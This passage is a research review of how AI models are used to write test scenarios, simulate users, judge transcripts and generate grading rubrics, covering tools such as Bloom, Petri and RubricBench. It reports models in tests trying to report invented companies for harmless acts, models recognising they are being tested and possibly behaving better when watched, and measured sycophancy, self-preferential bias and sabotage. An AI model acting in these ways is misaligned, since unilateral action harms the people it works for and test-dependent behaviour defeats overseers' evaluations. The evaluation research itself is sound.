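The team also checked the judge against people by scoring 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and comparing their scores with those of several judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true value for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. The team had refined the judge's instructions by correcting these two models' mistakes, and they note that this probably helped both. They also picked transcripts from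 across the range of scores, which makes it easier to agree on the order than if nearly all of them scored 1 or 2.

The elicitation rate depends on a threshold, which a rank correlation does not test, so the researchers also sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most consistently on the low and high groups, which is the agreement required for a threshold of 7. But the 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, and three or four transcripts per behaviour are far too few to show that the judge recognises any particular one well.

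### What happens when another model fills a role

To see how much the scenario writer matters, Gupta and colleagues had four models each write 100 scenarios for testing political bias. The scenarios covered a similar spread of topics but differed in slant. Grok 4 wrote many more questions with a Democratic slant than the others did, Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant, and GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly had users ask for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 had them ask about policy. A tested model that becomes partisan only when the user is partisan could look biased on Grok 4's scenarios and neutral on GPT-5's.

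Letting the writer search the web, and suggesting it look at the two American parties' sites, made the questions neutral and mostly about policy. Adding two politically charged examples, one from each side, made the questions more charged in both directions. According to the main text, the amount of reasoning the writer does had no meaningful effect, but according to the appendix, turning reasoning off gave an almost perfect political balance.

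The choice of rollout agent can hide a behaviour almost completely. Gupta and colleagues had four models act out fixed scenarios for three of the altered models, with Opus 4.1 as the judge each time. For the model that was supposed to grow more enthusiastic, the altered and ordinary versions differed by about 1 point in GPT-5's rollouts and about 6 points in the other agents' rollouts. The team's impression was that GPT-5 was better at simulating technical settings and Opus 4.1 at conversation, which may partly explain the gap.

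This sensitivity varies with the behaviour. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to users who press for agreement over five messages. It scores sycophancy (giving in or flattering) separately from failures to acknowledge the user's feelings, so a kind reply to a bereaved novelist doesn't count as flattery. Sycophancy rates stayed about the same with three different simulated users, but failures to acknowledge feelings became more common when a stronger model played the user.

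The choice of rollout agent matters, so researchers need a way to make it. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026), which adapted Bloom to test models in different cultural settings, compared seven candidates by how much of the unwanted behaviour each drew out. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 4.32 out of 10 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 4.09 at much lower cost, so the researchers chose Gemini 3 Flash. This criterion favours agents that push hard, whether or not real users would. They chose the scenario writer by asking people which of two scenarios was better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 32 of its 40 comparisons, and GPT-5.1 won 11 of its 40. That is a better test of quality, although it used only 48 scenarios and three in-house annotators.

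### Rankings that depend on the settings

Rates that change with the settings may be acceptable if the models stay in the same order. Gupta and colleagues checked whether they did for self-preferential bias in four Claude models, using Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and only 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the evaluating models did. With four models and four settings, chance could easily produce a W of 0.38 (p = 0.21).

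The two higher values of W, 0.63 and 0.66, show little agreement about the order of three of the four models. If one model always comes last, W is at least 0.6 even when the other three change places at random, and Sonnet 4.5 came last in nearly every setting. The researchers describe Sonnet 4.5 as the least biased at every level of reasoning, but W could not have fallen to 0.38 if it had always come last. Their evidence supports the claim that Sonnet 4.5 usually showed the least bias, but not a ranking of the other three.

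They ranked all four models in the same order as an earlier Anthropic evaluation of this bias, but they had seeded Bloom with four transcripts that imitated that evaluation. Without examples, Opus 4.1 wrote a different kind of scenario. For example, it asked the target to rank anonymous abstracts, one of which described a training method like Claude's. This is also a reasonable way to test for the bias, but it produced lower rates of it. The examples therefore partly determined which version of the behaviour Bloom measured.

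### Who should see what

In Bloom, one model plays the user, makes up the tool results and is told what the test is for. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) divides this information among several components. It tests the language model inside a telephone agent. The model reads a transcript of the caller's speech, uses the company's software and writes a reply for a speech program to read aloud. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the 490 scenarios, and the researchers reviewed each one.

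In one scenario, the target acts as a dairy cooperative's agent and phones a farmer to ask how much milk she will supply that evening. The simulated farmer has a private brief saying that she will supply none because a cow is ill, and that she gives the reason only if asked. The target has the cooperative's operating manual and 18 software tools, but not the brief. A simulated database confirms the record only if the target enters the right collection centre, the evening shift and the category "cattle health". Only the graders have the list of actions the target should take.

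If the simulated farmer could also see the database, she might say, "Please put it under cattle health," which would give the target an answer it should have worked out from the conversation and the manual. The target would pass, and the final score would not show that it had help.

Too much information can also distort the judge's grading. A judge told that the call should end with a record of zero milk may give credit for that outcome even if the database returned "not recorded". Mishra and colleagues describe this as grading what should have happened instead of what the transcript shows. They did not run a version of the benchmark without these separations, so the size of either effect is unknown.

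The grading has three parts. A computer program compares the tool calls with the expected actions. One judge scores the target on rules specific to the scenario, such as getting consent before acting. This judge receives the manual, the transcript and the facts that the program found, but not the program's verdicts or the weights. Another judge rates how the call went without being given the task.

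The results suggest that this split is worthwhile. Three of the seven models tested were within half a point of one another on the task but about 18 points apart on the conversation. One of the three, GPT-5.2, wrote nothing for the caller to hear on 2,672 of its 2,765 tool calls, so the line would have gone silent each time. A judge that knew the task had succeeded might well have overlooked this. The two judges detected faults that the researchers planted in test transcripts, but nobody has yet compared their scores with those of people who did not know which model was on the call.

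Mishra and colleagues give the simulated caller a list of steps instead of an exact script, which would work only if the target asked its questions in the order the writer expected. Each step has a trigger and a meaning, such as "when the agent asks for the estimate, say that no milk will come", and the caller chooses the words. A program rejects turns that skip ahead in the plan or reveal hidden labels. For each target, 8 to 19 scenarios were dropped, mostly because the caller kept breaking these rules. The researchers left them out of the average because a caller's mistake is no evidence about the target.

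### Separation that leaks, and conversations that stay fixed

Keeping information separate between models is harder when models also write the plans. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on needs that a user has implied but not stated. For example, a user who says everything is ready and the car needs loading tomorrow might welcome a packing list. One model, the planner, decides what the user reveals in each turn and writes the scoring criteria before the model being tested answers. Another model turns the planner's instructions into user messages in a set style, such as terse or chatty. The tested model sees only the conversation.

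Harfi and colleagues hid the user's style from the planner so that it would not write different criteria for chatty and terse users. But the planner follows a script, and the model that wrote the script was given the style, because a terse user has to reveal information more slowly. They acknowledge this and argue that it affects only the pace of the conversation. That is plausible, but this case shows that researchers have to check what influenced each text as well as which texts each model can read.

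They also handled variation between rollouts differently from Bloom. They ran each conversation once, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant, and then had each of 16 models answer only at the turns that counted, so every target responded to the same text. The drawback is that each target had to continue another model's conversation and could not show that it would have steered it somewhere better. When the researchers redid 20 of the conversations with GPT-5.5 as the assistant, the new ranking of models had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the old one.

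Changing the judge made more difference to the size of the gaps. GPT-5.4 was both the planner and the judge. On the hardest part of the test, offering something useful after the user has declared the task finished, GPT-5.5 led the next model by 25.5 points. On a sample of 50 conversations, the lead fell to 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and to 5.0 with Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 came first with all three judges.

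### Which scenarios survive

Model-written scenarios need checking before use, and the checks change what the test covers. Harfi and colleagues started with 500 candidate scenarios and kept 25. A model then wrote a script for each one in ten communication styles, making 250 scripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro audited the scripts, checking among other things that the clues were enough to infer the hidden need and that the target would not be told the need in advance. It passed 210, marked 40 as needing refinement and failed none. Three of the scripts that passed were lost to errors, and another nine were excluded because they broke the rules when the models acted them out. That left 198 of the 250 scripts, or 79 percent.

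Of the 50 scripts about work, 46 survived, but only 33 of the 50 about travel did, because travel scripts more often depended on current information that the target could not look up. All 198 conversations come from the same 25 situations. They help test whether a user's style matters, but they sample far fewer kinds of hidden need than 198 separate situations would.

Bloom has a diversity setting that controls this trade-off. At a diversity of 0.2, a set of 50 scenarios contains ten distinct ones and four variations on each. Gupta and colleagues ran individual scenarios five times each and found that scores were stable for scenarios with very high or very low averages, but could vary between runs for those in the middle. A set with many scenarios in the middle therefore needs more repeated runs.

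Some researchers select scenarios for difficulty, which can bias the comparison. For FIGS, Pulipaka and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash draft each scenario, criticise it and revise it five times. A simulated user then tried it on GPT-5.6 Luna, a model left out of the final comparison, and an auditor checked the transcript for realism and for a genuine chance to fail. The team made two scenarios for each combination of rule, subject and severity, about 1,000 in all, and ran both on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. If that model failed only one, they kept that one. Otherwise they chose at random.

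DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the eight models in the final comparison, so this step worked against it. Suppose a model fails any given scenario with probability f, the two candidates are independent, and the model always does the same thing on the same scenario. The chance that it fails the scenario they keep is

1 − (1 − f)²

With f = 0.24, this comes to 0.42. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed 42.3 percent of the sycophancy scenarios, so under these assumptions its rate without selection could have been as low as 24 percent. The real effect of selection is probably smaller, because the paired scenarios test the same rule and models' behavior varies between runs. The other models' rates may also be too high, to the extent that they fail the same scenarios as DeepSeek.

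Pulipaka and colleagues warn that DeepSeek's rate may be inflated, but note that it still falls in the middle of the range, from 26.2 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. That position doesn't show that the inflation was small, since DeepSeek might otherwise have been near the best. They could have avoided singling out one of the compared models by selecting with a model from outside the comparison, as they did when trying out the drafts.

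Their results also show that a writer's label for a scenario may not predict how hard it is. The writers gave high-severity scenarios more serious consequences and more persistent users, yet failure rates hardly differed by severity. In 16 runs, no model broke the rule to change its mind when the user supplies good evidence. The scenarios that test this rule therefore don't distinguish between models, but they are still useful for checking that the judge doesn't penalize a justified change of mind.

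### Scenarios and judges that assume one culture

If the description of a behaviour doesn't mention a country, the scenario writer has to assume one or leave the setting vague. Ayad and colleagues used Bloom to test 13 models, first without specifying a country and then specifying each of 12 countries, always in English. When no country was specified, the tests of political bias were mostly about American conservatives and progressives. The tests for non-Western countries included religion and colonial history.

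Some scores changed a lot when the scenarios were set in a particular country. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score for political bias fell from 8.78 out of 10 without a country to 2.72 across the twelve countries, while Kimi K2's score for sabotage rose from 4.67 to 8.31. However, each score without a country comes from nine conversations, and for most of the 78 combinations of model and behaviour, the uncertainty range for the gap includes zero. The large gap for Sonnet 4.5 also has several possible explanations. The model may be more even-handed about Egyptian politics than American politics, the Egyptian scenarios may have put less pressure on it, or the judge may have missed bias that an Egyptian reader would have noticed.

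To examine the judge, Ayad and colleagues had 60 people, five from each of 12 countries, read short transcripts and decide whether the AI had shown the behaviour fully, partly or not at all. The transcripts raised 11 questions of interpretation, such as whether helping with a practical task endorses the delusion behind it. The majority answer was the same in every country for only one question. The best candidate judges agreed moderately with the majority labels but varied less from country to country than people did, and the researchers conclude that such judges flatten cultural differences.

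This conclusion may be right, but the labels are weak evidence for it. Agreement between people from the same country averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranging from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria. Five other French annotators might easily have produced a different majority. Some of the disagreement between countries may also come from the transcripts, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had adapted to each culture. If a judge's ratings vary less than the labels, the reason may be partly that the labels are noisy, and not only that the judge overlooks cultural differences.

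### Petri and tests that follow the target's lead

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is better suited to finding unexpected behaviour than to measuring how often a known behaviour occurs. People write a starting instruction for each situation they want to explore. An *auditor* model then plans a conversation, plays the users and tools, and adapts to what the target model does. It can return to an earlier point and try something else, or write the beginning of the target's reply and let the target continue. A separate judge model scores the transcripts on several dimensions. The first trial used 111 instructions on 14 models. Bloom leaves out the rewinding and the prewritten openings, because a rate is hard to interpret if the auditor can keep trying until something works. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is.

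Some targets in the Petri trial also responded to the story instead of the facts. In some tests, the target worked for an invented company and found documents about wrongdoing during a routine task. Models sometimes tried to report the company even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or releasing clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that the models were following familiar narrative patterns. A hidden document is a strong hint that something is about to happen, and a scenario writer may add such hints without meaning to.

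### When the target recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a target's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better than it would in ordinary use. Details in model-written scenarios can reveal the test. For example, a tool may be suspiciously convenient for misbehaviour, or a user may write in complete paragraphs during an emergency. In Bloom's four main tests, only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly remarked that the situation seemed to be a test or was not what it appeared to be. In the Petri trial, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall misalignment score, but cautioned that the model's tendency to speculate about being tested complicates comparisons with other models.

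One response is to discard transcripts in which this happens. Gupta and colleagues had the judge score 150 conversations with Sonnet 4.5 for unrealism, invalidity and evaluation awareness, then removed those that scored 7 or more on these qualities. The elicitation rate for self-preferential bias rose slightly, because the removed conversations had shown less of the behaviour. As a hypothetical example, suppose 45 of 150 conversations show the behaviour, a rate of 30 percent. If the judge flags 30 conversations and only 3 of them show the behaviour, removing them leaves 42 out of 120, or 35 percent.

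The higher figure is not necessarily more accurate. If the target behaved well only because it recognised the test, removing those conversations corrects the score. But a target that reasons carefully may both notice oddities and avoid bias, in which case the filter discards genuine good behaviour. The filter also leaves different models with different sets of scenarios, because some comment on tests more than others. It misses conversations in which the target notices the test but doesn't mention it. Reporting the rate with and without the filter at least shows how much the filter changes the result.

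A better response is to make the test harder to recognise. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* added measures to make conversations more realistic. According to a summary of *Petri 2.0*, one of them is a classifier that flags implausible actions by the auditor. Because it checks the auditor, it doesn't depend on the target saying anything. Petri 3.0 later made a larger change. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*, it separates the auditor from the target so that researchers can change either more easily, and an add-on called Dish imitates the conditions in which people use a model.

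The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a version of Petri that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Improvements to Petri have practical consequences because Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. However, a realism classifier can miss some clues that a scenario is a test, and a more capable target model may detect them.

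## How a model writes a rubric for a judge

A judge scoring a target's response needs criteria if the task has no single right answer. In many chains, another model instance writes them.

### From a task to a score

Suppose the target has to summarise a medicine leaflet for patients in at most 100 words. The rubric writer reads the task and lists what a good summary needs. The list includes the word limit, which the task states, and requirements that the task only implies. For example, the summary has to name the drug, because it would be useless otherwise.

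The instructions given to the rubric writer affect which kind of criteria it finds. *EvalAgent* (2025), a study of unstated criteria, reproduces two prompts for writing checklists. One limits the checklist to constraints that the task instruction mentions, which would miss the drug's name. The other also allows "generally sensible criteria for the problem domain".

The writer then splits the requirements into single checks. "The summary is short and names the drug" has no clear answer when only half of it is true, so it becomes two criteria. The prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026) also tells the writer to put every detail the judge needs into the criterion. "Mentions the main side effects" would become "mentions drowsiness and nausea". This makes judging easier, but if the writer has the side effects wrong, a careful judge will grade against the wrong details.

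Finally, the writer gives each criterion a weight w. The judge's verdicts v, each 1 or 0 as before, combine into the score

s = (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / (sum of the positive weights)

The denominator leaves out negative weights, which some rubrics use to penalise faults such as dangerous advice. A response that meets every positive criterion and has no faults therefore scores 1, and one with serious faults can score below 0. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric scoring, raises negative scores to 0. This keeps scores between 0 and 1, but it can give a bad response and a dangerous one the same score.

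Some methods skip the weights and report the share of criteria met. Others score each criterion by the judge's confidence. If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the criterion counts as 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 instead of 1.

### What one missing criterion can do

Here is a possible rubric for the leaflet, with two responses:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
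| At most 100 words | 3 | Met | Met |
| Names the drug | 2 | Met | Met |
| Mentions the main side effects | 2 | Met | Met |
| Uses a friendly tone | 1 | Met | Not met |
| Score | | 8/8 = 1.00 | 7/8 = 0.88 |

The leaflet also warns patients not to drink alcohol while taking the medicine. The rubric writer overlooked this warning, which deserves a weight of 5, and only B includes it. With this criterion added, A scores 8/13 (0.62) and B scores 12/13 (0.92), so the omission had reversed the ranking. The judge made no mistakes, so a better judge would have given the same result. Any weight above 1 would have put B ahead, because B was only one point behind.

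The omission would not have changed the order of the two responses if both had included the warning or neither had. A test on responses that all handle the warning the same way would therefore not reveal the omission.

The writer could instead have added a 5-point penalty for omitting the warning. A would then score (8 − 5)/8 = 0.38 and B would stay at 0.88. If the writer includes both the reward and the penalty, A scores 3/13 (0.23) and B scores 12/13 (0.92). This counts one concern twice, and the gap between A and B is more than double what it was with the reward alone.

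### Working from the task alone

G-Eval (2023) came before most of these methods. People name a quality, such as coherence, and a model reasons step by step and fills in a form with a rating. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *CheckEval* that the rating is a bare number, such as "Naturalness: 2", so a reader can't see which fault lowered it. Later methods broke the rating into separate checks.

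TICK, which Cook and colleagues published in 2024, gives the rubric writer only the instruction and asks for yes-or-no questions. A response's score is the share of "yes" answers. Because the writer sees no responses, nobody has to collect them first and the criteria can't favour a particular one. But the writer has to guess where responses will differ. According to *RubricHub* (2026), rubrics written this way often become generic, contain invented requirements or fail to reflect what models produce.

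*RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses a strong model, GPT-4o, to write a checklist of five to ten questions for each task, and small models answer the questions about each response. The questions often contain the solution. For a task that asks for the 15th day after Christmas 2024, one question is whether the response gives "Jan 9 2025", so the judge doesn't have to work out the date. Wei and colleagues estimated that 1,000 runs of a test with 1,024 tasks would cost $3,400 with GPT-4o as the judge and $71 with Llama-3-8B, including about $3 for the checklists. As with a model-written answer key, if the date in the checklist is wrong, the judge will mark a right answer wrong.

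RocketEval can work from the task alone, but the version in *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a library that reimplements ten published methods, also gives the model that writes the checks a reference answer. The reference answer can make the checks more accurate, but it can also tie them to one way of solving the problem.

RocketEval can also learn weights from responses that people or a strong model have scored. In an engineering problem about a pressurised cylinder, the check on radial stress got a weight of 0.296, while the check on the inner radius got 0.069. The radius is needed for later steps, but Wei and colleagues explain that models rarely get it wrong. The learned weights therefore partly measure which checks separated past responses, rather than how much each requirement matters.

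### Headings chosen by people

In CheckEval, people divide a quality such as fluency into parts, including grammar and readability, and write a starting question for each, such as whether all the words are spelled correctly. GPT-4o then writes broader questions (are all the sentences complete?) and narrower ones (are proper nouns spelled correctly?). It also removes questions that are redundant, that belong under another heading, or for which "yes" doesn't indicate better quality.

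Lee and colleagues had tried letting models choose the headings, but the models mixed up qualities that the benchmark kept separate, such as coherence and fluency. Headings chosen by people prevent much of this confusion, but they also carry over people's blind spots. For example, if nobody includes safety as a heading for leaflet summaries, the model can write more questions about fluency and still leave out alcohol.

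Every question in CheckEval counts equally, so a concern gets more weight when the model writes more questions about it. If the model writes six questions about spelling and two about missing words, spelling has three times the weight. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) notes that generated checks vary in how much they cover, which makes such accidental weights likely.

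### Criteria drawn from contrasting responses

A rubric writer that sees a good and a bad response can look for what separates them. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the writer a task with a preferred and a rejected response. It asks for "hard rules", which restate explicit requirements, and "principles", which describe the qualities that explain the preference. In the leaflet example, a writer told that B is better would probably notice the alcohol warning.

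If A is labeled the better response, the same procedure could turn friendly tone into a major criterion. QUBRIC prompts the writer to treat whatever the better response does well and the worse one lacks as critical. The writer can't always tell whether that feature caused the preference or just accompanied it. The labels may also come from other models. For their science and medical tasks, Liu and colleagues used two reward models to choose the best and worst responses, so a bias toward long answers in those models could end up in the rubric as a principle.

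Liu and colleagues use these contrasts to train a smaller rubric writer. Once trained, the writer sees only the task, so it can't fit its criteria to the responses under test, although it may have learned general habits from the training pairs. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024), a method that writes new criteria for each request, allows the responses to influence the criteria more directly. When CARMO compares two responses, the writer can see both before it writes the criteria, so it may form a preference first and then produce criteria that justify it.

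Contrasts also depend on what current models can do. If no available response includes the alcohol warning, comparing them won't reveal that it is missing. To raise the standard, RubricHub compares two of the best responses and adds criteria that separate them. But it picks those responses by their scores on earlier rubrics, so a response that is excellent in a way those rubrics miss may never be chosen. *Rubricon* (2026) points out that much of the research doesn't test whether generated rubrics still work on responses from later, stronger models.

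It is also unclear how much the contrast helps. Zhou and Tan used GPT-5 mini to write checklists for 100 tasks, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and GPT-5 to score the responses. The preferred response scored higher 75 times with TICK and 70 times with a method that contrasts sample responses. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### Borrowing from the rubrics of similar tasks

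*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) gives the writer, Qwen3-14B, examples of human-written rubrics. For a new health question, the system finds the 20 most similar questions in HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, and shows the writer the rubrics for those questions. The writer doesn't see the physicians' rubric for the new question or any response to it.

They used 300 questions to compare this with other ways of preparing the same model. A small model rated how closely the generated criteria matched the physicians' criteria. Another test scored a physician-written response to each question with both rubrics and measured the rank correlation between the scores.

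| Preparation | Similarity of criteria | Correlation of scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 0.521 | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| 20 random examples | 0.548 | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| Training to imitate physicians' rubrics | 0.481 | 0.457 | 0.287 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.551 | 0.331 | 0.134 |
| 20 similar examples, with reasoning | 0.558 | 0.495 | 0.374 |
| 20 similar examples, without reasoning | 0.567 | 0.545 | 0.408 |
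| Physicians' own rubrics | – | 1 | 0.366 |

Similar examples gave the best results without training, but the benefit of similarity is smaller than it looks in the table. The writer with random examples was apparently using its reasoning mode, so the fair comparison is between 0.466 and 0.495. That gap is too small to mean much with 300 questions, and turning reasoning off made a larger difference.

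One of Dhole and Agichtein's examples suggests why seeing any rubrics helps. A woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. Given only the task, the model wrote five criteria that add points and five that subtract them. All five negative criteria are safety rules that a good response would follow. For example, a response loses 5 points if it "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". The positive points add up to 17 and the negative points to −17. Taken literally, a response that meets all ten criteria scores 0, while one that meets the positive five and breaks every safety rule scores 1.

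If this mistake is common, it would explain why the average score without examples was below zero. The physicians word their negative criteria as faults, such as failing to tell the user to call for help. When given similar rubrics as examples, the model made the mistake in only one of its five negative criteria for this question. Random examples also brought the average score close to the physicians', so much of the improvement may come from learning the format.

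The writer can also copy flaws from the example rubrics. Its rubric for the woman in labour has two criteria worth 10 points each for advising a transfer, and a penalty of 10 for failing to stress it. The physicians' rubric double-counts transfer similarly. Across the questions, when the writer was given similar examples, the share of generated criteria with no close match in the physicians' rubric fell from 56 to 42 percent, but the criteria overlapped more. The method also needs a collection of good rubrics from the same field, which a researcher testing something new may not have.

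### One rubric for every task, or a new one for each

With one fixed rubric, experts can read every criterion, and a score of 0.8 means roughly the same on every task. But criteria that suit every task have to be general. A criterion such as "The response is complete" leaves the judge to decide whether a leaflet summary needs the alcohol warning. A target can also learn to satisfy general criteria superficially, for example by using bullet points to look thorough.

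If the model writes a new rubric for each task, the criterion can name the warning, but researchers have more text to check. At seven criteria per task, a test with 1,000 tasks has 7,000 criteria, and few researchers will read them all. Scores on different tasks are also harder to compare, because one rubric may be stricter than another. Researchers can still compare targets if the judge uses the same rubric for every target on the same task.

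### CARMO's theorem

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues offer a mathematical argument against fixed rubrics. They treat each criterion cᵢ and the true quality R as numbers assigned to every pair of request and response. A fixed rubric predicts R with a weighted sum, α₁c₁ + … + αₙcₙ + β. Their theorem is that for any finite set of criteria, there is some R that varies between responses but has zero correlation with every such sum. The rubric's best prediction is then the same number for every response, and its average squared error equals the variance of R.

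For example, say the only criterion is a word limit and there are four equally common summaries. Summaries 1 and 2 meet the limit, and summaries 1 and 3 include the alcohol warning. If quality depends only on the warning, half of the summaries within the limit are good, and so are half of those over it. Knowing whether a summary meets the limit therefore doesn't help, and the best guess for every summary is 0.5. The general proof is the same argument in more dimensions. Weighted sums of n criteria cover at most n directions in the space of possible standards (ignoring constants). When there are many more possible responses than criteria, some direction is always left uncovered, and R can lie in that direction.

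The theorem implies very little about ordinary tasks. For any given rubric, the proof constructs R so that the rubric will fail. It gives no reason to think that what patients need from a leaflet resembles that R. The theorem would still hold for a rubric that captured 95 percent of the variation in quality on every task people care about.

The result also applies only to weighted sums. Suppose one criterion is whether a summary uses medical terms and another is whether its reader is a doctor. A summary is good if it meets both criteria or neither. If all four combinations are equally common, quality has no correlation with any weighted sum of the two criteria, even though the two together determine it. A fixed rubric could handle this with a single criterion, "the vocabulary suits the reader".

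The theorem does not favour writing a new rubric for each task either, because that rubric is also a finite list, and the same construction produces a standard on which it fails. The paper offers only an informal conjecture that adaptive criteria escape the problem, and the conjecture depends on the writer finding the right criteria. A companion theorem shows that a rubric with only relevant criteria predicts better than one of the same length with some irrelevant ones, but it assumes that the adaptive rubric is the relevant one. The researchers say that the theorems are meant to explain how fixed criteria can fail, and do not refute their performance in practice. Chen and colleagues go further, citing the work as showing that fixed rubrics struggle to approximate complex standards.

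### Tests of fixed and per-task rubrics

On ordinary tasks, Wei and colleagues compared RocketEval's checklists, which are specific to each task, with six fixed questions about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. When Llama-3-8B judged pairs of responses, it agreed with people on 46.9 percent of pairs using the fixed questions and 63.8 percent using the checklists. The checklists helped much less when the same judge ranked whole models, where the rank correlation with a large public vote was 0.972 for the fixed questions and 0.979 for the checklists. Some weaker judges, however, also ranked models far better with the checklists.

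The per-task questions often contained GPT-4o's solution, while the fixed questions did not. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of specific criteria from the benefit of being told the answer. These judges were small models from 2024 or earlier, and a stronger judge might not need the answer.

Dhole and Agichtein compared rubrics written by physicians at three levels of detail: five general criteria, 37 criteria shared by many questions, and criteria for each question. Judges were best at picking the good response from a pair when they used the most specific rubrics. With the general criteria, both responses often passed, which produced a tie. However, the researchers made the bad responses by telling a model to follow rubrics from unrelated questions. Such responses will easily fail criteria written for the actual question, so the test probably exaggerates the advantage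 of specific rubrics.

In another setting, a shared rubric did at least as well. Zhou and Tan scored 100 author replies to peer reviewers. Scores from a checklist built from three general dimensions had a correlation of 0.267 with the reviewers' ratings, against 0.253 for checklists written for each case. Both correlations are low, and the ratings also depend on the paper itself, so this is weak evidence for either approach. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that the best way to write a checklist varied with the judge and the task.

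Researchers can also combine the two. *LiveEvalBench* (2026), which tests models on building websites, gives each evaluator a fixed set of criteria. The evaluator that tries out the site also gets criteria drawn from the user's request, such as a working search box if the user asked for one. The list is the same for every model that answers the request, but the evaluator decides how to carry out each check after looking at the site. One model may put the search box in a menu and another on the front page.

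## How generated rubrics compare with rubrics written by people

In RubricBench, which Zhang and colleagues released in March 2026, judge models were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with rubrics written by people than with their own. Studies of other tasks, using other measures, have found the two kinds of rubric to be anywhere from nearly equivalent to almost unrelated.

### One judge, three conditions

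RubricBench has 1,147 pairs of responses from existing collections, each with a label for the better response. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if it met at least one of three conditions:

- The request combined several requirements, some of them unstated. For example, an explanation of blockchain for grandparents has to avoid jargon.
- The worse response looked better, because it was at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident.
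- Judge models' written assessments of the pair turned up at least two kinds of reasoning error.

Two annotators then wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists and dropped any criteria the annotators did not agree on. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria. The models also wrote their rubrics from the request alone, so the annotators had no more information than the models did.

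Each judge chose between the two responses with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the human rubric. The table shows the percentage of pairs each judge got right.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
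| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Guessing would score 50. Apart from DeepSeek-V3.2, the judges gained 1.6 to 6.5 points from their own rubrics, and with 1,147 pairs the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, Shen and colleagues found a case where generated rubrics made GPT-4o a worse judge than no rubric. Stronger judges did not clearly have a smaller gap between their scores with their own rubrics and with human ones. The gap was 26.7 points for GPT-4o mini and 28.3 for GPT-5.1, although Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest, at 22.1. Developers have since released stronger models, which may write better rubrics.

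Zhang and colleagues also tried using more computation to generate the rubrics. When they increased the number of rubrics sampled for each request from 4 to 32, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57 percent. Having the model revise its rubric repeatedly also made no real difference. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 percent with just two criteria picked at random from the human rubric. The generated rubrics were evidently missing something that more attempts from the same prompt did not supply.

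### Impossible and unsafe requests

Some of the generated rubrics failed because they required responses to meet unrealistic demands. One user asks for Java code that converts queries written in SQL, a standard database language, into queries for MongoDB, which works differently. The user wants the code to "handle all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human rubric requires the response to admit this, say which queries it supports and write code for those. The generated rubric requires full coverage. It also requires a particular software library and programming pattern that the user didn't mention.

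Response A presents a partial converter as complete. Response B says that a complete converter isn't feasible and offers a converter for a limited set of queries. Under the generated rubric, the judge passes A despite its false claim and fails B for being incomplete, even though B is honest about its limits. Under the human rubric, the judge fails A and passes B.

The gap was widest for safety. Judges using generated rubrics chose the better response in 25 to 39 percent of the safety pairs, depending on the model and the rubric-writing method. With human rubrics, the figure was 89 to 95 percent. In one pair, the user asks for a lurid description of a real singer's headless body. The human rubric requires a brief, respectful refusal, while the generated one has criteria for sensory detail and for following the requested story in full.

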